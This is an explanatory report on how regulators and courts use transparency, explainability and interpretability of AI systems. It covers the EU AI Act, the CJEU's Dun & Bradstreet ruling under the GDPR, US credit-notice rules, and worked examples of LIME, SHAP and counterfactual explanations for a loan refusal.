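# Interpretability as a tool for regulators: transparency, explainability and what each can prove about an AI system

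## What do transparency, explainability and interpretability mean?

Transparency, explainability and interpretability are ways of knowing something about an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Legislators, standards bodies and courts rely on them to hold the people who build or run such a system accountable for what it does. The terms are near-synonyms in everyday speech, and much legislation treats them that way, but the difference matters when someone has to act on the information. A company can publish a full description of its system, or give a customer a clear reason for a decision, even though nobody, including the company, knows what made the system produce that decision.

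### Why a trained network has no readable rules

In a conventional lending program, a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. Anyone with the code can find the line responsible for a refusal. A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, contains no such line. Its developers connect many simple arithmetic units in layers and feed in past examples, such as old loan applications with a record of who repaid. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the strength of every connection until the network's answers fit the records. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that stay fixed once training ends.

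When a new application arrives, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. Take three inputs: income (x₁), debt (x₂) and years at the current address (x₃). A typical unit in the first layer computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the w's are weights and b is a constant that training also sets. The result h is an activation, and it changes with every application. Units in the next layer take these activations as their inputs, and so on until the last layer yields the output, here a score that the lender compares with a cut-off. No step along the way has to correspond to a thought such as "too much debt". One idea can spread across many units, and one unit can respond to several unrelated things.

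A large language model, the type of network that generates text, uses the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a European think tank on regulation, observes that these weights specify the model completely but do little to help a person understand it.

A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term "black box" for both. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the model if the company published it. A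 court order could force that disclosure, but it would help much less with a neural network, which even its owner may be unable to understand.

### One refusal, described three ways

Suppose a lender's network scores an application for a loan below the cut-off, and the lender refuses it. (The case is invented, and so are its details.)

From here on, transparency means disclosing information about a system: the fact that it is used, and its data, design, tests, limits and incidents. The lender might state on its website that a neural network scores all applications, that the developer trained it on 200,000 past loans, that it misjudged six in a hundred borrowers in testing, and that staff review scores close to the cut-off. The applicant can learn a fair amount about the system from this, but nothing about why their own application was refused.

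Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output or behaviour. The lender writes to the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. It might instead give a counterfactual explanation, a form that Rudin discusses, and write that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

Interpretability here means an understanding, gained through research, of what drives a model's outputs. For example, a team with full access to the network might find a pattern of activations in a middle layer that tracks the applicant's postcode. If the team suppresses the pattern and runs the application again, and the score rises above the cut-off, the team can make a claim about what inside the model caused the original score. This finding does not make the letter false, since a smaller debt might also have raised the score enough, but it gives a supervisor worried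 about discrimination information that the letter left out.

Transparency, explainability and interpretability can each exist without the other two. A lender could publish every weight in its network and still give a rejected applicant no reason for the refusal. A lender that publishes nothing can still send applicants its reasons, which may have been written by a separate program that never examines the network's internals. A research team's finding about those internals could stay in a developer's files without reaching the public or the applicant.

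The reasons given for an output may not match what actually produced it, even if the letter stating them is clear, courteous and useful to the applicant. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) quotes a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that calls a similar notion explanation accuracy.

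### How official texts use the words

NIST also publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which uses these terms differently from the usage just given. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and interpretability is the meaning of its output in the context of its designed purpose. The chapter also pairs each term with a question. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user.

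Under these definitions, the team's finding about the postcode pattern in the loan example belongs to explainability because it describes a mechanism, and the letter belongs to interpretability because it tells the applicant why the decision was made. A researcher who works on the internals of networks would come close to swapping the two labels. NIST's own usage has also changed. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability to whether the output can support a meaningful decision. The 2023 text is under revision, so anyone who cites "the NIST definition" needs to give the year.

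The European Union's AI Act instead treats explainability as part of transparency. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to seven non-binding principles that an expert group drew up for the Commission in 2019. One of these, transparency, means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, telling deployers (the organisations that use a system) what it can and cannot do, and telling affected persons about their rights. The lender's website and its letter would both count as transparency on this reading.

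Article 13 sets the binding rule for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, must make its operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (*Article 13*, European Commission text consolidated to 27 July 2026). The instructions for use must contain, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and a description of the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining it. They must also describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output as part of human oversight. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on which annex makes the system high-risk (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

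In Article 13, "interpret" refers to a person making sense of a system's output. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.43 must be able to tell what the number means, how far to trust it and when to set it aside. Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that studies a model's internal computations to identify what the model represents and which parts cause its behaviour. Article 13 does not mention weights or activations, and a provider could plausibly satisfy much of it with a good manual and honestly reported error rates. A team could also trace the postcode pattern in full without helping the loan officer interpret a single score. The accompanying *Recital 72* at artificialintelligenceact.eu goes a little further, stating that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. CERRE takes this to mean its general workings and principles, such as the class of model and its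 known weaknesses.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act uses transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably, and that the ambiguity creates enough liability risk to deter investment. The paper does not measure the lost investment. Its criticism is also partly of a superseded text, because it quotes the draft of Article 13, which referred to "users", but the overlap between the terms remains in recital 27. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) compared the draft Act with the technical field of explainable AI and found that they differ fundamentally on what transparency and explainability are. By contrast, *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 publications on the Act and human-centred AI, follows the Act in treating transparency as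 the broader term that covers explainability and interpretability.

### How researchers use them

Computer scientists are no more uniform. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers claimed interpretability for their models without defining it, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. He sorts them into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else the model can tell a person after the fact. His "transparency" has nothing to do with publication. It is a property of the model, and it comes in three grades:

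- Simulatability: a person could take the inputs and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example that it will settle on a single solution.

Credit scoring shows why the grades need separate names. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression, a method that multiplies each feature (debt ratio, number of late payments and so on) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Lipton reports that the company cited interpretability as a reason for this choice. A clerk could check a score by hand if the model used a handful of features, but nobody could if it used thousands. Each weight would still have a meaning, but a compact neural network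 might then be easier to follow. Individual weights can also mislead. In one of Lipton's examples, vaccination appears to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes indicators of age and immune deficiency.

Rudin instead distinguishes models that people can understand because of their form from black boxes that are explained afterwards. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form its designers have constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the domain, though she adds that no all-purpose definition is possible. Her example is a list of three if-then rules on age, sex and prior offences, which an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS does, and it serves as its own explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to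 a model that people cannot understand in itself. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it agreed with the original model in every case and for the same reasons, the original would be unnecessary.

Her position applies to the refused loan because records of income and debt are structured data with meaningful features, and on such data she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. A supervisor could reasonably ask the lender why it needs a neural network. The argument applies less well to large language models, which take in free text and perform many tasks, so researchers have had to look inside these networks instead of replacing them with simpler models.

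In the older schemes, that work is post hoc in timing because it happens after training, but it addresses the question that Lipton puts under transparency. He anticipated this overlap and called his division useful but not absolute. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws a clearer distinction for this report, between how a model functions internally and how it behaves.

Because "transparent" is used in these different ways, two people can honestly disagree about whether a system is transparent. Under the technical definition that CERRE cites from Arrieta and co-authors, a model is transparent if a person can understand it by itself. COMPAS may well meet that definition, on Rudin's reading of its documentation, but it is not transparent in the ordinary sense of being disclosed, because its owner keeps it secret. A neural network with published weights is disclosed but does not meet the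 technical definition.

### Who needs the information, and to do what

The applicant wants to know whether the lender got her facts wrong, whether she can change the outcome, and whether she has grounds to complain. Lipton suggests that an explanation helps with this only if it rests on claims that could be shown to be false and gives the person a way to contest them. If the lender says "Your debts of $30,000 are too high for your income," she can dispute the figure with a bank statement, but "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" gives her no specific claim to check.

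The loan officer who acts for the deployer needs to know what the score leaves out to decide whether to follow it or override it. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge must consider it separately, and that many judges may not know this. An officer who learns that an applicant has just started a better-paid job has the same problem if nobody has told her whether the network already takes the new job into account.

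Supervisors look at all of the lender's decisions, so a single letter helps them very little. They need test results, documentation and a way to repeat the checks. According to CERRE, the technical documentation required by Article 11 of the AI Act must allow authorities to assess compliance, while Article 13 gives deployers selected and condensed parts of it and also protects trade secrets. Affected persons have a separate right under Article 86. Söderlund's doctoral thesis on AI transparency in EU law argues that information for individuals remains relevant, but that enforcement depends on transparency for oversight bodies.

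A court usually has to judge one past decision that two parties dispute. It needs the version of the network that made the decision, a record of the inputs, and a causal explanation that the other side's expert can test. Faithfulness matters most here. An approximate reason may be good enough for an applicant planning her next application, but a judge who relies on one to find or rule out discrimination could decide the case on a factor that played no part in the model's decision.

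### Ways of investigating, and how much access they need

An investigator can test whether postcode drives the refusals in two ways. Behavioural interpretability means inferring what drives a model from how its outputs respond to controlled changes in its inputs. The investigator submits a thousand applications, resubmits them with only the postcode changed, and counts the decisions that flip. With mechanistic interpretability, the investigator finds the pattern in the model's activations that carries the postcode and changes it directly.

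Behavioural testing is cheaper and requires only permission to use the system, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The possible inputs are so numerous, Casper and colleagues note, that investigators must use rules of thumb to choose among them, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. Mechanistic analysis avoids that problem, but it relies on a human judgement, such as that a pattern of numbers means "postcode", which needs its own evidence.

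What an investigator can do depends on what the system's owner opens up. The usual scale, borrowed from software testing, has three levels.

| Access | What the investigator can reach | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit invented applications and compare the scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well | Also read, for example, the activations of one layer |
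| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain it | Trace the postcode pattern, suppress it and rerun the application |

Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This is transparency in the sense of disclosure to an auditor, and even having the full weights does not provide this information. They also describe an arrangement that would allow mechanistic work by letting the auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

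*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators currently typically have only black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that outside evaluators often cannot examine a model's activations or weights.

The middle level, grey-box access, needs care in a contract or statute because its definition varies. Charnock and colleagues, like Casper and colleagues, define it to include a partial view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, with no view of the internals. A lender that buys its network from a supplier and keeps good logs has grey-box access under the second definition but black-box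 access under the first. Either way, it could not check the claim about the postcode pattern.

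## What must the law's explanation to an affected person contain?

A rejected loan applicant cannot inspect the lender's AI system or commission tests on it, so she depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her. In the European Union, that duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The leading judgment on the duty is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union delivered on 27 February 2025.

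Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still take such decisions if a contract requires it, legislation allows it or the person consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears in neither article. It appears in recital 71, and recitals guide the reading of a law without creating duties of their own.

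### A refused contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian customer (CK in the judgment) wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

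It lost in October 2019. The Federal Administrative Court found that CK still could not understand how D&B had arrived at her score. The company had sent her a score with the statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". D&B disclosed nothing further after this ruling became final, and the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered the duty already fulfilled. CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to spell out what D&B must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who proposed this minimum:

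- the personal data that D&B had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

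An invented scorecard shows what such a disclosure would allow. Suppose that three factors count equally:

score = (age points + address points + sex points) / 3

If CK's values are 60, 90 and 75, her score is 225 / 3 = 75. If the operator accepts everyone above 50, this formula and these values cannot have produced the refusal. CK could do the calculation herself and would know that the formula, data or cut-off she was given was wrong.

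The Vienna court suspected a mismatch of this kind. Paragraph 27 of the judgment records clear indications that D&B's information did not match the facts. The score CK received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether a person must be able to verify what a company tells her. It reasoned that a company could otherwise supply incorrect information, which would make the right of access useless.

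### The dispute over whether the right existed

Legal scholars had disagreed since before the GDPR applied about whether it gave someone like CK any right to an explanation. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. They argued that Article 15(1)(h) covers only the general explanation, so people have just a limited right to be informed. Its wording repeats that of Articles 13 and 14, which require companies to inform people around the time they collect data, before there is a decision to explain. The promise of an explanation "of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, and the negotiators had left it out of the binding safeguards in Article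 22.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that, since the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, information is meaningful only if it helps them do so. They also doubted that the general account can be separated so neatly from the particular one. Someone who knows how a deterministic system treats its inputs, and who knows her own inputs, can work out why she got her result.

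Under the narrow reading, D&B could plausibly have met its duty to CK with a general description of its scoring method. Under the broader reading, it had to tell her enough to dispute a refusal that made no sense given the information she had.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court's reasoning was close to that of Selbst and Powles. It began with the word "meaningful", which differs across the language versions of the GDPR. The equivalent word means "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese texts, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "important" in the Spanish and Polish, while the German and English words also suggest that a reader can understand the information. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so a controller cannot pick the easiest one. It then considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that people who do not understand why a decision was made cannot properly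 state their view of it or contest it.

The Court therefore concluded, in paragraph 57, that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the mechanism works and the result, which are the two kinds of explanation that Wachter and her co-authors had distinguished. Under paragraph 58, the explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The controller must present this information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

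Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself, because a layperson could not understand either (paragraph 59). For the neural network in the loan example, either one would run to many pages of numbers. Under the ruling, D&B could hand over all four items on the Vienna expert's list and still fail to meet the standard if CK could not follow them. The judgment does not, however, stop a national court from ordering a formula alongside a plain explanation.

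Under the Court's guidance, an explanation must let the person understand which of her personal data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release does not bind the Court. For profiling like D&B's, the judgment suggests that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. This is the counterfactual form of the letter in the loan example. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) traces such explanations to another 2017 paper by Wachter and co-authors, so a leading sceptic of the right helped to introduce the format the Court suggested. Günther and colleagues also warn that a correct counterfactual can mislead an applicant about what will happen when she reapplies.

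The word "actually" matters most for CK's own dispute. If the operator relied on a different profiling result from the one D&B reported to her, D&B must explain the difference and describe the procedure that led to the result the operator used (paragraph 65). A clear account of a calculation the company did not use would therefore breach the duty. This comes close to requiring faithfulness, although the Court did not use the term.

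The Court was much less generous about letting CK check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to determine for herself that it was accurate. The Court confirmed that she may verify her personal data, for example that D&B has her correct date of birth, and that she may obtain the credit profile if D&B withheld it. It did not give her a right to recalculate the score or see other people's results. Although she is entitled to a true explanation, she may therefore have to rely on someone else to verify it.

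### When the company claims a trade secret

D&B had relied on secrecy from the start, supported by Paragraph 4(6) of the Austrian data protection law, which as a rule excluded access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. Secrecy can justify limiting what a person receives, but not refusing her all information.

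A company that claims information is secret must now give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information contains personal data about third parties, as the expert's list of other customers' scores might. Staff of data protection authorities already owe a duty of professional secrecy, and the EU directive on trade secrets lets a court restrict access to documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each party and their lawyers.

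The procedure can fill part of the gap the Court left on verification. CK may receive a page in plain language while an expert working for the court examines the formula. But the formula alone would not settle her case, because a company can hand over a genuine formula that it did not apply to her. The expert would also need a record of her inputs, the version of the scoring rule in use at the time, and the result D&B sent to the operator.

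### The separate right in the AI Act

The AI Act also lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that has based a decision on a high-risk system's output, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's copy of the amended text. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, notes that the right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

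Article 86 applies even when a decision is not fully automated, so it covers cases that the GDPR may miss. If a loan officer looks at a score of 0.43, reads the application and refuses it, the lender can argue that the decision was not based solely on automated processing. That argument has been weaker since December 2023, when the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. But if the officer really weighs other evidence, Article 86 may be the applicant's only route to an explanation under these two laws.

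The right to an explanation under Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, accepts that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right "lingers in the shadow" of the older one.

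The phrase "the role of the AI system" refers to the system's part in the decision procedure, so a lender might answer that the score counted for half, that an officer checked the payslips, and that high debts and a short employment record decided the matter. It is less clear whether the lender must also explain why the network gave a score of 0.43. Many deployers buy their systems and could not explain this. Günther and colleagues point out that the duty falls on the deployer, who could base the explanation on material the provider supplies under Article 13.

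BEUC wants courts and companies to read Article 86 in the light of C-203/22. It argues that Article 86 and the GDPR provision in that case both use the word "meaningful" and both exist so that people can exercise further rights. For Article 86, that means the right under Article 85 to complain to a market surveillance authority. The argument from purpose is partly persuasive, but BEUC extends it to information that would reveal biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight, which seems a lot to read into the "main elements of the decision". The Court was interpreting only the GDPR, and BEUC itself asks for official guidelines, and for new legislation if those prove inadequate. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a fixed time when they refuse to explain.

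### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them. With one minor exception, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

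Formally, the right in Article 86 already applies. The article is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. That date was 2 August 2026, and the copy of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the amendment, lists the same date for this right.

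A rejected applicant who invoked Article 86 in October 2026 would have difficulty, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Her lawyer could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which anyone can already read. The amended Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. Under it, "this Regulation", and not merely Chapter III, applies to operators of high-risk systems that came onto the market before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every credit-scoring system now in use came onto the market before that date. If courts read the provision literally, a private lender's customers cannot enforce Article 86 before December 2027, or afterwards for as long as the lender keeps an old system without significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must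 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, applicants in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant who faces an "adverse action", such as a refusal, is entitled to a statement of the specific and principal reasons. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, says these notices are meant to help consumers understand the reasons, improve their credit status and correct creditors' mistakes.

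The official commentary on Regulation B also deals with scoring systems. It prescribes no single way of picking the reasons but describes methods that are acceptable. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people whose total was at or just above the pass mark:

shortfall on a factor = average points of those who narrowly passed − applicant's points

Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income, 10 for debt and 12 for years at her address, against averages of 35, 32 and 15. Her shortfalls are 5, 22 and 3, so the lender names debt first. The commentary requires the lender to cite only factors that the system actually scored and to include every principal reason. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

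This arithmetic works because a scorecard assigns separate points to each factor. A neural network has no such points, and the effect of debt on its output may change with income or age. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, confirmed that companies must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. The law firm Goodwin (2022) observed that lenders and even model developers may not fully understand the reasoning behind some outputs, and that the CFPB did not accept this as grounds for an exemption.

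Under CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could rely on the checklist of common reasons on the Bureau's sample forms only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal ones. In the Bureau's example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. A notice that cites "insufficient projected income" would lead her to check her earnings without telling her that her profession was the reason. Such a notice would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that profession is a sign of future income.

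The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) of 12 May 2025. It explained that it would issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a sufficient interest in relying on non-binding guidance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center's library entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) lists that circular as withdrawn and cites the notice.

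Lenders would be unwise to treat opaque models as now exempt, because the circulars interpreted ECOA and Regulation B, and an agency cannot repeal a statute by withdrawing its comments on it. In the withdrawal notice, the Bureau complains that guidance "in many instances" departed from the statutory text, but its examples concern other subjects and it raises no specific objection to the two circulars on algorithms. The consumer-law centre NCLC therefore overstates the point in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) when it claims that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents. In practice, the withdrawal weakens enforcement. The Bureau announced that it would not prioritise action against companies that ignore the withdrawn guidance, which leaves more of the enforcement to other agencies and to applicants who sue.

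### How much must the company know about its model?

The three regimes differ in scope and in what they oblige the company to provide.

| Rule | Who must explain | Which decisions | What the person must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Taken on the basis of an Annex III system's output, with significant effects | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |
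| ECOA and Regulation B | The creditor | Adverse decisions on credit, with or without an algorithm | The specific, principal reasons |

All three require information relevant to the person's own case, so a general description of the lender's technology is not enough. The GDPR sets the most explicit standard of intelligibility, while Regulation B requires only a short list of factors. The basis for challenge varies more. CK can use her explanation to contest the decision before a human. An American applicant can correct an error or sue for discrimination, but ECOA gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

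None of these rules mentions weights or activations. If the model is a short scorecard, its principles and its internals are the same thing, and the company has only to put them into plain words. D&B may have been in that position, since the court's expert believed that a formula, a few values and a set of intervals would describe its method. With a neural network, the lender can produce the kind of statement that the Court suggested by changing one input at a time and running the model again. If f is the network's score, t the cut-off and x the applicant's data, it looks for similar data x′ such that

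f(x) < t ≤ f(x′)

and reports the difference between x and x′. This takes only black-box access, together with a record of the original inputs and the same version of the model.

The explanation must also be true, which is a harder requirement to meet. The Court held that complexity does not relieve a controller of its duty, and the CFPB took the same view of creditors. A lender that cannot establish its real reasons therefore has a legal problem, but the law does not require it to solve that problem by studying the model's activations. The lender could instead switch to one of the simpler models that Rudin recommends, which may well be cheaper for ordinary credit data.

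The postcode pattern from the loan example shows where these duties stop. A lender that feeds the postcode into its network must disclose that use under the GDPR, and must name the postcode under Regulation B if it was a principal reason. But if the lender never collects postcodes and the network infers an equivalent from the applicant's shopping and phone data, the postcode appears on no list of inputs and nobody can vary it in a test. The lender could send the applicant an honest letter about her debts without knowing that the pattern exists. Neither the GDPR right, Article 86 nor Regulation B expressly requires the lender to search the network's internals for such a pattern.

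## Can a post hoc explanation prove why a decision was made?

Under the Court of Justice's ruling in C-203/22, a lender that refuses someone based on a neural network's score must describe the procedure it actually applied. But the network contains no readable procedure to copy out. The lender can instead use a post hoc explanation method, a separate program that runs the finished model on many inputs and converts the results into reasons. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Each explains one decision at a time and can work from the model's inputs and outputs alone, so lenders can use these methods on almost any model, including one bought from a supplier.

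All three methods can produce correct statements about a model. But there are many correct statements about a single refusal, and they can differ on the main reason for it.

### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It relies on the hope that a complicated model behaves simply in the neighbourhood of one person, much as a curved road looks straight over a few metres. For a refused applicant, the program takes four steps:

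1. It invents many similar applicants by making random changes to her income, debt and other data.
2. It runs the lender's model on all of them and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the invented applicants who are closest to her.
4. It fits a short formula, such as 0.6 × income − 0.9 × debt, that reproduces the weighted scores as well as possible.

The numbers in the short formula are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the task as a search for the simple model g that minimises

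Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, x′ is each invented applicant in turn, π(x′) measures how close that applicant is to the real one, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of features in the formula. The first term favours a formula that is accurate near the real applicant, and the second favours a short one. Whoever runs the program chooses how quickly the weight π(x′) falls with distance, and a different choice can give a different formula.

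### Counterfactuals: a change that would have reversed the decision

In its strictest form, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a rejected applicant's data that would have led the model to accept her. It therefore also shows that the model would reject anyone whose data are closer to hers than the changed version is. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call this a strong counterfactual and point out that practical programs do not find it, but search near the applicant's data until they reach some point the model accepts. This weak counterfactual shows only that the model rejects the applicant and accepts one hypothetical person.

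"Smallest" also needs a yardstick. Someone has to decide how many dollars of income count as much as one year at the same address.

### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP applies the formula to the features, dividing among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group.

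The program first needs a value v(S) for every set S of features. In the version most people use, v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have values taken from members of the reference group. The contribution of feature j is then

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in the average score when the applicant's own value for j goes in. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the result an average over all the orders in which the features could enter.

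In an invented example, a credit score uses two features and an applicant scores 20. The table gives the average scores for two possible reference groups: all past applicants, and past applicants whose incomes are closer to hers.

| Features set to the applicant's values | All past applicants | Applicants with similar incomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 |
| Income only | 40 | 44 |
| Debt only | 45 | 30 |
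| Income and debt | 20 | 20 |

With two features, both weights are one half. Against all past applicants, the contributions are

income = ½(40 − 50) + ½(20 − 45) = −17.5

debt = ½(45 − 50) + ½(20 − 40) = −12.5

The SHAP contributions add up to −30, the gap between 20 and 50. They always add up this way if the program calculates them exactly. A chart of these numbers would show income as the main reason for the low score.

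Against applicants with similar incomes, the same formula gives

income = ½(44 − 45) + ½(20 − 30) = −5.5

debt = ½(30 − 45) + ½(20 − 44) = −19.5

Debt is now the main reason by a wide margin, although the applicant, the model and the score are the same. Both charts are correct. The first shows why she scored lower than applicants in general, and the second shows why she scored lower than people with similar incomes. A lender could honestly write "your income is too low" based on the first chart or "your debts are too high" based on the second.

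In the example, measured against all past applicants, her income alone lowers the average by 10 points and her debt alone lowers it by 5, but together they lower it by 30. The remaining 15 points come from the combination of low income and high debt, and SHAP gives half of them to each feature. This equal split is a convention of Shapley's formula that a chart does not show, and nothing in the lender's model corresponds to it.

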